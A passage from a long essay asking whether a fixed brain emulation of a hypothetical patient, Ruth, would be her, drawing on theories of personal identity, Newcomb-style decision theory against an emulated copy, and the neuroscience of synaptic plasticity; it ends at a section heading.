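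His reply is especially awkward for a fixed emulation. If Ruth were the exact pattern of her synapses on Monday, she would have ceased to exist by Tuesday, and the emulation would be the only Ruth left. A patternist would do better to say that Ruth is the rule by which her brain goes from one state to the next, since a rule can stay the same while the states vary. But that rule includes how her synapses change with experience. A fixed emulation follows a different rule, so on this view it isn't Ruth.

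Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object to uploading because it would put a gap in a person's existence, and they argue that material things cannot have such gaps. Olson says he could not understand their argument for this. The claim is disputable, since many people would say that a watch still exists after a repairer has taken it apart and put it back together. Olson suspects that the real obstacle is that a thing must help cause its own continued existence. On this view, food and medical care can contribute, but outside causes cannot be the only ones, as the scanner and computer are in uploading. The scan leaves Ruth alive, so her own life has no gap. Any gap would be in the emulation's existence, for instance if her file sits on a disk until Wednesday.

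Corabi and Schneider are also pessimistic about gradual replacement, which Chalmers thought the most hopeful route, because they think it raises exactly the same issues. In Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done*, Schneider goes further and says that an upload would not be conscious and would not be you. These are separate claims, because an emulation could be conscious and still be somebody else. If it were not conscious at all, Ruth would have little reason to worry about whether its future was hers.

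### Olson's concession about what we care about

Animalism has limited bearing on decisions, because Olson separates who someone is from what we care about. He grants that most of us find mental continuity more interesting and important than mere physical continuity. When we follow a story, we usually want to know who has inherited the hero's mind rather than which animal he is.

In *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016), David Shoemaker says that what is at stake includes anticipating future experiences, special concern for one's own future, compensation, responsibility, and how other people recognise and treat us. Gurba's *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (2023) describes both Shoemaker and Olson as arguing that being the same individual over time is irrelevant to matters such as responsibility and self-concern. Gurba disagrees, and holds that any account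 of our identity has ethical implications.

Olson gives an example in which identity plainly does not matter. Two societies of admirers own the same scan of the philosopher Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants only a replica, so that it can ask decades of accumulated questions without disturbing Wittgenstein himself. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself. Olson's complaint is that the two societies would have to do the same thing. Still, the British would get what they wanted, because a replica would answer the questions just as well. Someone who wants only to predict Ruth's answer on Friday is in the same position, and can fully accept animalism.

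Self-concern is less clear. Olson imagines kidnappers who are about to copy his brain without harming it and then torture either him or the copy. If the copying preserved what matters, he should not care which they chose. But he would much rather they tortured the copy, even if he were completely selfish. He has to choose before the scan, before the two could grow apart, so a lack of plasticity cannot explain his preference. He says he is not very confident about it, however, and he may be wrong about his own interests. Olson's *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) returns to the question of whether uploading might be just as good for us even if it could not move us to a computer.

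An animalist can therefore give the emulation's future a good deal of weight or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that animalism would leave someone no self-interested reason to prefer teleportation to annihilation, but that follows only if self-interest has to track identity. Hershenov dislikes separating the two, because he thinks a view on which what matters to Ruth could continue in somebody else conflicts with how we think of ourselves. Ruth, deciding about her spine, might well agree with him. If she does, she will take no comfort in the emulation, however much its learning rules improve.

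### A person as something that unfolds over time

The historian Michael Bess doubts that a scan could capture a person, because a person exists only across time, as a brain interacts with a body, a place and other people. In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, he compares a scan to recording a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and claiming to have the whole work. In his view, an accurate scan would have to record the brain's activity over many years, perhaps through an implant fitted in early childhood.

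The comparison is a good objection to a scan of someone's momentary brain activity, but a weaker one to a scan of her synapses. A millisecond of sound contains no trace of the bars before it, but Ruth's synapses on Monday contain traces of much of her life, which is how she can remember her childhood. A scan made at one moment could therefore capture much of her past. Bess's point is stronger when applied to the future. If being Ruth means continuing to interact with the world and be changed by it, then a copy whose synapses never change, unlike a plastic copy, has stopped doing something essential.

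Bess requires much more than plasticity, including hormones, pain, hunger, lapses of memory, friends and enemies, so a constant-chemistry emulation would fail too. Some of these can't be necessary for remaining the same individual, since people who lose the use of most of their bodies after a spinal injury are still themselves to their families. Bess concludes that an upload without these things would not be recognisably human, which is a different objection from saying that it would not be Ruth.

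Narrative accounts are more specific about the kind of development a person needs. Marya Schechtman (2011), in *Personal identity*, describes them as views on which the unity of a person's life is the unity of a narrative. She defends such a view in her 1996 book *The Constitution of Selves*, where she mainly asks which actions, experiences and traits are truly someone's own. She answers that a person makes them her own by fitting them into an understanding of her life as a whole, most of which she never puts into words. On this view, Ruth has to be able to explain herself when someone asks, and her story has to fit the basic facts.

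A fixed emulation could explain quite well why, on Monday, Ruth was dreading her surgery on Friday. But ten years later it would still wake up believing it had an operation that Friday. Its story about its life would be wrong every morning until somebody corrected it. An emulation that learned could continue the story.

On Schechtman's account this is a serious defect, though it may not show that the emulation is a different person. Someone could fail to make her life into a single story and still be one person. The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that many people, including himself, do not experience their lives as stories.

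Michael Bratman's work on planning gives a reason to care about development that does not depend on stories. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that intending to do something is more than wanting to do it most. Suppose Ruth decides on Tuesday to have the operation. Her intention is fairly stable, so she does not reopen the question every morning. It also gives her new problems to solve, such as who will look after the dog, and rules out conflicting options, such as a trip that weekend. In later work, Bratman argues that such plans help make up the psychological ties that hold a person together over time.

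A fixed emulation soon loses any new plan it makes, and it keeps its original plans even after carrying them out. If Ruth was planning to write to her sister, the emulation could write the letter on Tuesday and start the same letter again on Wednesday. A diary could tell it that the letter had been sent. But an entry saying "we decided to have the operation" does not bring back the reasons for the decision, and an emulation that still felt Monday's dread might decide again.

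Parfit left open how much weight each kind of psychological connection should have. If Bratman is right about what plans do, new intentions should get more weight than their number alone would give them, and the case for treating the fixed emulation as Ruth is weaker than a count of surviving traits would suggest.

### The direct objection from plasticity

Some critics of uploading argue that a mind cannot be separated from a brain that keeps reorganising itself in response to learning and injury. They therefore think a mind is less like a text than like the Mona Lisa, of which even a perfect copy is only a copy. The neuroscientist Elissa Newport and her collaborators found that when a baby suffers damage to the left side of the brain around birth, the right side can take over work that the left side usually does. By contrast, if someone deletes half of a computer program's code, the other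 half does not learn to do its job. The critics conclude that an upload would lack something that makes the mind what it is.

The obvious reply is that programmers can simulate a changing brain, including its chemistry. A program can model synapses that grow and weaken even if the circuits of the chip it runs on don't change. If part of the simulated brain were damaged, the rest could adapt.

This reply seems right because deleting half the program, as in the example, would remove the rules by which the simulated neurons work. That is more like suspending the laws of chemistry in half of Ruth's head than giving her a stroke. To imitate a stroke, an engineer would delete half the simulated synapses and leave the rules alone. Whether the rest recovered would depend on how accurate the rules were. It is also odd to define an upload as a perfect copy of everything a brain does and then object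 that it cannot learn, since learning is one of the things a brain does.

But the reply only shows that an emulation could have plasticity. If Ruth's hospital has a fixed emulation, its doctors cannot answer a worry about it by pointing out that somebody could have built one that changes. The two sides might well agree about the fixed emulation, since people who defend uploading readily accept that an inadequate copy of a mind would not be the same mind. They disagree with their critics about whether every copy has to be inadequate.

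The reply also does not specify how accurate the simulated change must be. An approximate emulation develops, but it might develop as some other patient would have after the same week. Plasticity varies with age, and babies' brains rewire much more readily than adults'. An emulation that ran for decades on Ruth's present learning rules would therefore become steadily less accurate about how she learns, even if the rules were perfect on the day of the scan. Someone who objects to a fixed emulation because Ruth develops should presumably want it to develop as she would.

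### A sleeper, a patient and a dying woman

A view that requires people to develop could easily exclude too many people. In a dreamless sleep, Ruth is carrying out no plans and adding nothing to her life story. Under a general anaesthetic, she is doing even less. If she has an hour to live, she has almost no time left to develop. She is plainly Ruth in all three cases. Carboncopies' *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* points to medical cases that should break the stream of consciousness, yet we do not treat the patient as someone new. It then suggests that a person's identity lies in her memories at a given moment, with no requirement about what happens over time. That view would count both the sleeping Ruth and the fixed emulation as Ruth.

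Animalists have no difficulty with these cases, because Ruth's biological life continues in each. Those who require a capacity to develop need to distinguish lacking that capacity from not exercising it. Animalists also use this familiar distinction. Olson treats "person" as a word for what something can do, like "locomotor", his term for anything that can move under its own power. A missile is still a locomotor while it sits in its silo, just as a woman is still a person while she sleeps.

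In the three-part model, someone has the capacity to change if some experience would, given enough time, alter the lasting settings w. The sleeper has this capacity because an alarm clock would start her learning again. The patient has it because the drug will wear off and her brain's rule for changing w will still work. The dying woman has it because she would go on changing if she lived. A fixed emulation lacks it because no experience would alter its w, however long it ran.

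The dying woman also changes more than she appears to. If a nurse tells her at the start of the hour that her son is on his way, she can talk about something else for forty minutes and still be listening for the door. She has very little future, but she is using the same capacity for lasting change that she has used all her life. Her case shows that a person doesn't need much time ahead of her, but not that she could do without lasting change altogether.

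Whether a fixed emulation has the capacity to change depends on why it is fixed. If its software contains Ruth's own rules for changing synapses and the operator has switched them off, it is quite like a patient under anaesthetic, because switching them on again would restore something that was already there. If nobody ever measured those rules, an engineer could still add a learning rule, but that would supply a capacity the emulation lacked, whereas an anaesthetist only has to wait for the drug to wear off. Two emulations could therefore behave identically all week even though only one of them has the capacity to change.

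Severe amnesia is a harder test than anaesthesia, because the patient has lost much of the capacity to change, yet her family has no doubt who she is. This suggests that the capacity comes in degrees, or that a person can survive losing part of it. Either possibility makes it harder to say that a fixed emulation cannot be Ruth at all.

The capacity to change is also not enough for everything that Schechtman and Bratman care about. A reset emulation has this capacity and uses it, but the operator erases the results every night. Someone who spent thirty years under anaesthetic would keep the capacity throughout, but would add nothing to their life story and finish no plans. So the capacity to change may allow the sleeping Ruth to count as Ruth, but carrying out a month-long plan requires a month of lasting changes.

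A fixed emulation still matches Ruth's brain exactly at the first step after the scan, so nobody could tell from its behavior at that point that it lacks the capacity to change. If that capacity is essential to being Ruth, the emulation is already not Ruth. This result is strange if the question is what she would say in the next few seconds, but much less strange if she wants someone to take over a decision that will need her attention until Friday.

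## The view that the same decision procedure is enough

Sometimes people need Ruth's emulation only to give the answer she would give to one question. Some decision theorists would then count the emulation as Ruth for that choice if it runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs. A decision procedure here is the mapping from a person's situation and information to their choice. The emulation's body, history and even ability to learn would not matter. It would not have to be the same person as Ruth, and a twin who reasoned exactly as she does would also count.

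This view is about how Ruth should reason when something she cares about depends on what the emulation chooses. If the two will certainly give the same answer, she may have reason to think as though she were choosing for both. The view leaves open whether she should look forward to the emulation's future.

### Newcomb's problem with an emulation as the predictor

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known puzzle of this kind, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. In one version, Ruth sits in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. She can take both boxes or only box B. The night before, an experimenter gave the same choice to her emulation. He put $1,000,000 in Ruth's box B if the emulation took only box B, and left Ruth's box B empty if it took both. Ruth knows all this, and that the emulation nearly always chooses as she does.

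Causal decision theorists think people should judge an action by what it brings about. Nothing Ruth does now can change what the experimenter did last night. If box B is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both, so she should take both.

Evidential decision theorists think people should choose the action they would be most pleased to learn they had taken. If Ruth takes only box B, the emulation probably did the same, and the box is probably full. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) calculate the average winnings when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who takes one box gets $990,000 on average, and someone who takes both gets $11,000. Causal decision theorists can accept these figures as a forecast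 of how much each kind of person will win, but they deny that the forecast gives Ruth a reason to give up $1,000.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other turns down the $1,000. As in Newcomb's problem, neither can control whether they get the million. The only difference is that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice instead of a prediction.

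Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction does not have to come first, as long as the chooser cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process that a person could have used to predict the choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or "a pattern of bits in a computer". It might also be a poor one, and another prisoner is a replica of a sort. José Luis Bermúdez later disputed that the two problems are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defended Lewis.

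Ruth could therefore play against her emulation, with each in a separate room. If both reason as causal decision theorists, they defect and get $1,000 each, and if both reason as evidential decision theorists, they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. Lewis would have defected, no matter how certain he was that the two players would decide alike.

Leslie (1991) draws the opposite conclusion from Lewis's points. He imagines an exact double in another half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does. By throwing a stone at a bird, he ensures that a second bird dies too. He calls this "quasi-causing" and admits that it is not true causation, but thinks it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

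### What functional decision theory adds

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory. It says Ruth should choose the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results, taking into account everywhere the procedure runs. If it also runs in the emulation, she and the emulation will either both cooperate or both defect, so she should cooperate with it. For the same reason, she should take only box B.

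Evidential decision theory gives the same answers in these two cases, but for a different reason, as a medical example shows. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. If Ruth smokes, that is evidence that she has the lesion, so on the standard evidential theory she should abstain. But abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without making her any safer. On functional decision theory she should smoke, because the lesion does not depend on her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the example is confused and that evidential theorists have a reasonable defence against it, but it still shows the kind of correlation they want Ruth to ignore.

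Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both answers depend on the same sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, nothing connects their colours, and painting one green would leave the other pink. They call the connection between the answers "subjunctive dependence".

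In symbols, let V be the value of the outcome and a the action Ruth is considering. Let do(…) mean setting one variable and recalculating only what depends on it. The three theories then tell her to choose the a that maximises different averages:

- Evidential: E[V | ACT = a]
- Causal: E[V | do(ACT = a)]
- Functional: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

ACT is what Ruth's body does. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure, given her beliefs P, a map G of what depends on what, and her observations x. When nothing correlates with her action except its effects, all three theories agree. This is probably true of her decision about spinal surgery, unless somebody makes part of it depend on the emulation.

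Suppose a surgeon will operate only on patients who will keep attending a tedious follow-up study, and he asks the emulation whether Ruth would. Once she has had the operation, she gains nothing by attending, so under both causal and evidential decision theory she should stop going. But if she would stop, an accurate emulation would have said so, and the surgeon would not have operated. Under functional decision theory, she should keep attending. The case has the same structure as one of Parfit's, in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if she thinks he will pay her afterwards.

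Ruth probably does not need a new theory for this, because people who care about keeping promises would attend anyway. Schwarz argues more generally in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an engineer could get most of the benefits by building a causal decision theorist who cares about others and has some pride.

### How alike the two have to be

For causal decision theorists, no degree of likeness would change Ruth's choice, because her action still has no effect on the emulation's. For evidential decision theorists, the likeness has to pass a threshold that depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the emulation chooses as Ruth does, whichever option she takes. In Newcomb's problem, her expected winnings are:

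- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box is better when p exceeds 0.5005, so an emulation that predicts barely better than a coin toss is accurate enough. Lewis writes this threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the $1,000 divided by the value of the $1,000,000. If box A held $500,000, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

Now suppose Ruth and the emulation play a prisoner's dilemma with smaller differences between the prizes. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating is worth 3p to Ruth, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, about 0.714.

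A high rate of agreement does not by itself meet these thresholds. Lewis averages the chance of a match if the chooser takes the thousand and the chance if he leaves it. Suppose Ruth and her emulation each take one box 80% of the time, independently, and Ruth knows this. They agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the chance that the emulation took one box is 80% whatever she does, so she learns nothing about the box from her choice. Lewis's average is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, so she should take both boxes.

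An emulation that does not change as Ruth does could meet a threshold at first and fail it later. Suppose that p starts at 0.95 and that its excess over a coin toss halves every year:

p = 0.5 + 0.45 × 2^(−t)

Here t is the number of years since the scan. The curve is made up, and the real rate would depend on how quickly changes in her brain alter her choices. On this curve, p falls below 0.714 after about 1.1 years and below 0.5005 after about 9.8 years.

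Whether the emulation is enough like Ruth depends on the decision. After five years, p is about 0.514. On the evidential theory, she should still take one box, because she can expect about $514,000 from taking one and $487,000 from taking both. In the prisoner's dilemma, she should defect, because she can expect about 1.5 from cooperating and 2.9 from defecting.

### Why functional decision theory cannot borrow the thresholds

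In functional decision theory, it matters why two people choose alike as well as how often they do. Ruth and her sister might choose alike 75% of the time because they grew up in the same house. That much agreement would be enough for an evidential theorist to cooperate. But if the sister's habits come from her childhood, she would have made the same choice even if Ruth's reasoning had ended differently.

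Suppose the emulation's answer has probability q of coming from the same computation as Ruth's, in which case the two must match. Otherwise its answer is a coin toss unconnected to hers. The probability of a match is then p = q + (1 − q)/2, and the thresholds for q are 0.001 in Newcomb's problem and about 0.43 in the prisoner's dilemma. A functional decision theorist could use these figures, but counting how often the two agree would not be enough to find q. Agreement of 75% fits a q of 0.5, but it also fits a q of zero if a shared upbringing explains the correlation.

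Yudkowsky and Soares do allow for error once they have the map G, which shows what depends on what. In one example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, but only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying. At any error rate above 0.1%, paying is cheaper. This calculation requires G, and they say that working out how to construct it is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

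A fixed emulation is a harder case than an exact emulation with the same inputs as Ruth, because Ruth has changed since the scan. But two calculators of different design can compute the same sum, so a difference inside the emulation need not matter if it has no bearing on the choice. Soares's *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) similarly argues that a copy of a person's whole mind would draw the same odd picture that the person draws on a whim, but cooperation needs only another instance of the person's decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind".

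A fixed emulation might therefore still use Ruth's procedure for deciding a question about money long after it had stopped sharing her opinions about surgery. This view allows for that, which is an advantage over theories that require one verdict about the whole person. But it is hard to tell whether the relevant part is still the same.

### Schwarz on supposing a different answer

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. One of his main objections concerns how Ruth weighs up taking both boxes. Her decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it in fact returns "one box" for her inputs, it could no more have returned "both" than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. To consider taking both boxes, she has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and Schwarz says that we have no good models for doing so. Mathematicians suppose that there is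 a largest prime in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if Ruth's procedure had returned "both", box B would have been both empty and full.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate some of this. They point out that mathematicians reason about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Ruth also needs to work out only how the emulation's answer would change, and can leave the rest of mathematics as it is. This is a fair reply while she is still deliberating, since she does not yet know what her procedure returns, but it gives no rule for deciding what else would be different.

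The lack of a rule matters most for imperfect emulations. Schwarz asks whether we can suppose a different output for one problem while holding fixed the outputs for other problems. A fixed emulation with Monday's settings is, in effect, solving a slightly different problem from the one Ruth solves on Friday. To decide whether to take one box using Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, Ruth needs to know whether her procedure would also have returned "both" on Monday's inputs if it had returned "both" on Friday's.

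Schwarz also objects that when Ruth considers an option, she has to suppose that everyone who follows functional decision theory and faces the same choice would take it too. In his example, a man is sure that having a child would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So under functional decision theory he should have the child, while a causal decision theorist in his place would stay childless and be happier.

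In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn replies that the example is unfair because the father follows functional decision theory whichever theory the son follows. If the father instead follows the same theory as his son, causal decision theorists in this position are never born. This revised case favours functional decision theory, but it does not change Schwarz's verdict on the original one. Schwarz's example also shows that many people could count as the same person for a decision, so Ruth's reasoning might have to cover strangers and ancestors as well as her emulation.

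### MacAskill on when two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact about whether a physical system runs Ruth's procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If a minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign, but if the convention there is the opposite of ours, the two calculators do the same thing. The foreign calculator's circuits are the same either way, so what it computes depends on how people read its display. Whether Ruth should take one box would then depend on how somebody chose to read the emulation's outputs.

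One commenter on the essay replies that the two systems need only be isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one translation connects them. A simulation that answered in French would be just as good a guide to what Ruth will do. The translation that matters is the one the experimenter uses in the problem, when he interprets the emulation's answer to decide how to fill the box.

This seems a good enough reply for an accurate emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition already allows a relabelling of states, and the engineers would have built the translation from the scan. The reply is less convincing as a general theory, because a loose enough translation can match almost anything to anything. MacAskill suggests that some process in the American economy might happen to be isomorphic to Ruth's reasoning, and then she would have to consider the economy when choosing a box. The decision theorist Abram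 Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this result. He adds that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on which computation a brain performs needs such an account anyway. Many people who expect emulations to be conscious hold that view.

MacAskill's other objection is that a predictor can predict Ruth's choice without running anything like her procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could just check her nationality. Under functional decision theory, she should then take both boxes, even if the predictor is very reliable. MacAskill thinks this undermines the case for the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

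Several commenters think the result is correct. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, an English chooser gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. The commenters seem right about this case. It follows that an emulation can matter to the decision in a way that an equally accurate questionnaire does not. If both were right 90% of the time, an evidential decision theorist would treat them alike, but a functional decision theorist would take one box if the emulation made the prediction and both boxes if the questionnaire did.

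MacAskill objects that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of predictor. Engineers could build a long series of models of Ruth, from a questionnaire to a full emulation, and somewhere in the series a tiny change would reverse the advice. A commenter answers that good advice often reverses suddenly. For example, if one hotel gradually raises its price, at some point a traveller should switch to another.

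But at the point where the traveller should switch, it hardly matters which hotel she picks. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, the estimated advantage would jump from $1,000 for taking both boxes to $979,000 for taking one. A functional decision theorist could make this change gradual by treating dependence as uncertain, with probability q. Ruth would then switch when q was 0.001, where the two options are worth the same, but she would still need a way to estimate q for each model in the series.

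### When Ruth cannot tell which one she is

To get a useful prediction, the experimenter has to show the emulation two boxes and convince it that the choice is real. If he does this well, anyone sitting in front of the boxes has to admit that she might be the emulation. Even a causal decision theorist then has a reason to take only box B. If she is the emulation, taking only box B causes the experimenter to put $1,000,000 in Ruth's box. If she is Ruth, taking only box B costs her $1,000. Taking only box B is better if the chance that she is the emulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

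This argument assumes that the emulation cares whether Ruth gets the money. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that someone who cares only about herself could reason differently. If she is the emulation, the run ends as soon as she chooses, so nothing she does matters to her. If she is Ruth, she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so she should take both. A participant in the discussion of *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* denies that functional decision theory requires caring about a copy, since each twin in the prisoner's dilemma wants only a shorter sentence and recognises that the other will make the same decision. That is correct about functional decision theory, but the causal argument from uncertainty does require the emulation to care about Ruth.

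Concern for the other player can lead a causal decision theorist to cooperate. Uncertainty about which player she is does not help if she is selfish, because defecting earns her more in either position. Suppose Ruth gives the emulation's winnings a fraction c of the weight she gives her own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better for her whatever the emulation does once c exceeds 2/3. (If it cooperates, she compares 3 + 3c with 5. If it defects, she compares 5c with 1 + c.) Someone who regards the emulation's future as largely her own could therefore cooperate without believing that they share a decision procedure.

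MacAskill's Bomb case is much less comfortable. Ruth must take one of two open boxes, and the right one costs $100. A predictor once simulated her, planning to put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Ruth can see the bomb, and the predictor wrote in a note that she expected Ruth to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, Ruth should take the left box and burn to death, because if her decision procedure returned "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

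MacAskill thinks that any sound theory must tell people to take the better of two outcomes when they are certain of both. Demski replies that we should judge Ruth's policy by the odds before she saw the box. The policy saves her $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and she is like a gambler who has lost a very good bet. This is a good argument for committing to the left box in advance, but it is much harder to accept as advice to Ruth when she is looking at the bomb. The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats this family of theories as being about commitment, which may better describe what they get right.

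Another commenter points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box and Ruth sees a bomb there, she can tell that she is the real Ruth and that the predictor has made its very rare mistake. She should then go right, and the commenter thinks functional decision theorists can agree. If the simulation also saw a bomb, she cannot rule out being the simulation.

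Memory could give Ruth the same kind of clue in Newcomb's problem. On Friday she remembers Tuesday's conversation with the second surgeon, and she has slept three times since. A fixed emulation could not have kept such a memory, so Ruth could decide to take both boxes if she has a lasting memory from after the scan, and one box otherwise. The emulation would take one box, the experimenter would fill box B, and Ruth would leave with $1,001,000.

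A functional decision theorist could approve of this rule, since the theory treats different observations as different inputs. Ruth and the emulation would run the same procedure but choose differently, because the emulation lacks an input that Ruth has. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to give the emulation convincing memories of her whole week, which means changing its lasting settings.

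## How quickly a fixed emulation's choices would differ from the person's

By Friday, Ruth and her emulation have been separate for four days. Researchers disagree about how much lasting change an emulation needs in such a short run. Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers could leave out the birth of new neurons if the emulation ran for only a few days, because that process takes more than a week. Zanichelli and colleagues require full plasticity in their "minimal brain emulation", however short the run.

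The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Sandberg and Bostrom's exception applies only if nobody expects the emulation to adapt or to form truly long-term memories. They say synaptic spines, the small bumps on a neuron that receive many of its inputs, can change within hours to days, and they think this is probably important for learning. Other changes are much faster. Hebbian plasticity, in which synapses change according to how the neurons on either side fire together, takes seconds to minutes to start and can last for days, possibly for life (Zenke and Gerstner, 2017, *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*). Ruth's brain will have changed in this way before she leaves the second surgeon's office.

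So four days is plenty of time for a brain to change, but it is harder to say which changes would alter a choice, and how soon.

### Holding a thought for a few seconds

The fastest changes are short-term facilitation and depression, in which a neuron's synapses temporarily pass on a stronger or weaker signal when it fires several times in quick succession. Zenke and Gerstner say that the effect of four rapid spikes (single pulses of firing) typically fades within a few hundred milliseconds, though some short-term changes last for seconds or longer. A fixed emulation keeps these changes, but an engineer with a tighter budget might freeze them too. Sandberg and Bostrom think they are very likely to be necessary, and mention their probable role in hearing and controlling movement. Without them, Ruth's emulation might have trouble following speech from the first sentence it heard.

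A fixed emulation might also lose track of its own thoughts. On one theory, people hold things in mind through short-term changes in synapses. According to *Alterations of neural activity in the prefrontal cortex*, vigorous firing leaves extra calcium in a neuron's terminals, which alters how much transmitter the neuron releases the next time it fires. The synapse keeps a trace of what the neuron was responding to, even while the neuron is silent. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* reports that the trace fades in about a second unless something reactivates it. It also describes an experiment by Rose and colleagues in which a magnetic pulse to the head brought back the brain activity associated with an item people were remembering but not focusing on. If working memory depends entirely on such traces, an emulation without them could not compare two risks, because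 it would lose the first while thinking about the second.

The older theory is that the neurons keep firing. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Asynchronous firing and off-states in working memory maintenance*, using two monkeys that had to remember for about three seconds where a spot had appeared. They recorded 2,297 neurons in the prefrontal cortex over 13 sessions. Individual neurons went quiet, but the population as a whole kept firing through the delay, and its silences lasted no longer than chance would produce. The information about the spot fluctuated but never disappeared. When it was weak, the neurons' preference for particular locations shrank by 78% on average, and mistakes were more likely.

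These results suggest that firing alone can hold a simple fact for a few seconds, so an emulation with frozen synapses might be able to do the same. But the monkeys also had short-term synaptic changes, which may have contributed. Remembering a spot for three seconds is also much easier than keeping a surgeon's argument in mind for an hour.

### How an experience reaches the synapses

For the news to last beyond the conversation, it has to alter Ruth's lasting settings, w. The best-known rule for how this happens is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. As Gerstner and Sjostrom (2010), in *Spike-timing dependent plasticity*, define it, a synapse in many parts of the brain grows stronger if the sending neuron repeatedly fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one. If the order is reversed, the synapse usually grows weaker. Let Δt be the time at which the receiving neuron fires minus the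 time at which the sending neuron fires. Each pair of spikes then changes the synapse by:

- W(Δt) = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sending neuron fires first
- W(Δt) = −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋) if the receiving neuron fires first

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change in each direction, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect shrinks as the gap between the spikes grows. *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity and Short-Term Plasticity Jointly Control the Excitation of Hebbian Plasticity* puts both time constants at roughly 20 milliseconds, so a gap of 5 milliseconds produces 78% of the largest change and a gap of 40 milliseconds produces 14%. In the same paper, A₊τ₊ must be smaller than A₋τ₋ so that randomly timed spikes weaken a synapse on balance, because otherwise chance coincidences would keep strengthening it.

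Timing alone would store a great many coincidences that do not matter to Ruth. Many models therefore add a third factor, a chemical signal that something important has happened:

Δw = η × M × e

Here η is the learning rate, and e is an "eligibility trace", a temporary mark that the paired spikes leave on the synapse. M is how far a neuromodulator such as dopamine is above or below its usual level. The mark becomes a lasting change only if the chemical signal arrives before the mark fades. In mouse brain tissue, Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine enlarged dendritic spines only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input (*A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, 2014).

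In a fixed emulation, the spikes and the dopamine would both occur, but they would not change w. The emulation could be disappointed by a treatment and show it just as Ruth would, but an hour later it would expect as much from the treatment as before.

In Knowing Neurons' *Uploading the Brain* (2018), the neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall says that much of memory depends on each neuron's excitability, or how readily it fires, as well as on synapses. Neurons adjust their excitability by altering their ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through, and she says this happens over anywhere from hundreds of milliseconds to days. That range makes it hard to separate fast activity from lasting settings. An engineer who treated all excitability as lasting and froze it would also freeze some properties that normally change in less time than it takes to say a sentence.

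### What happens overnight

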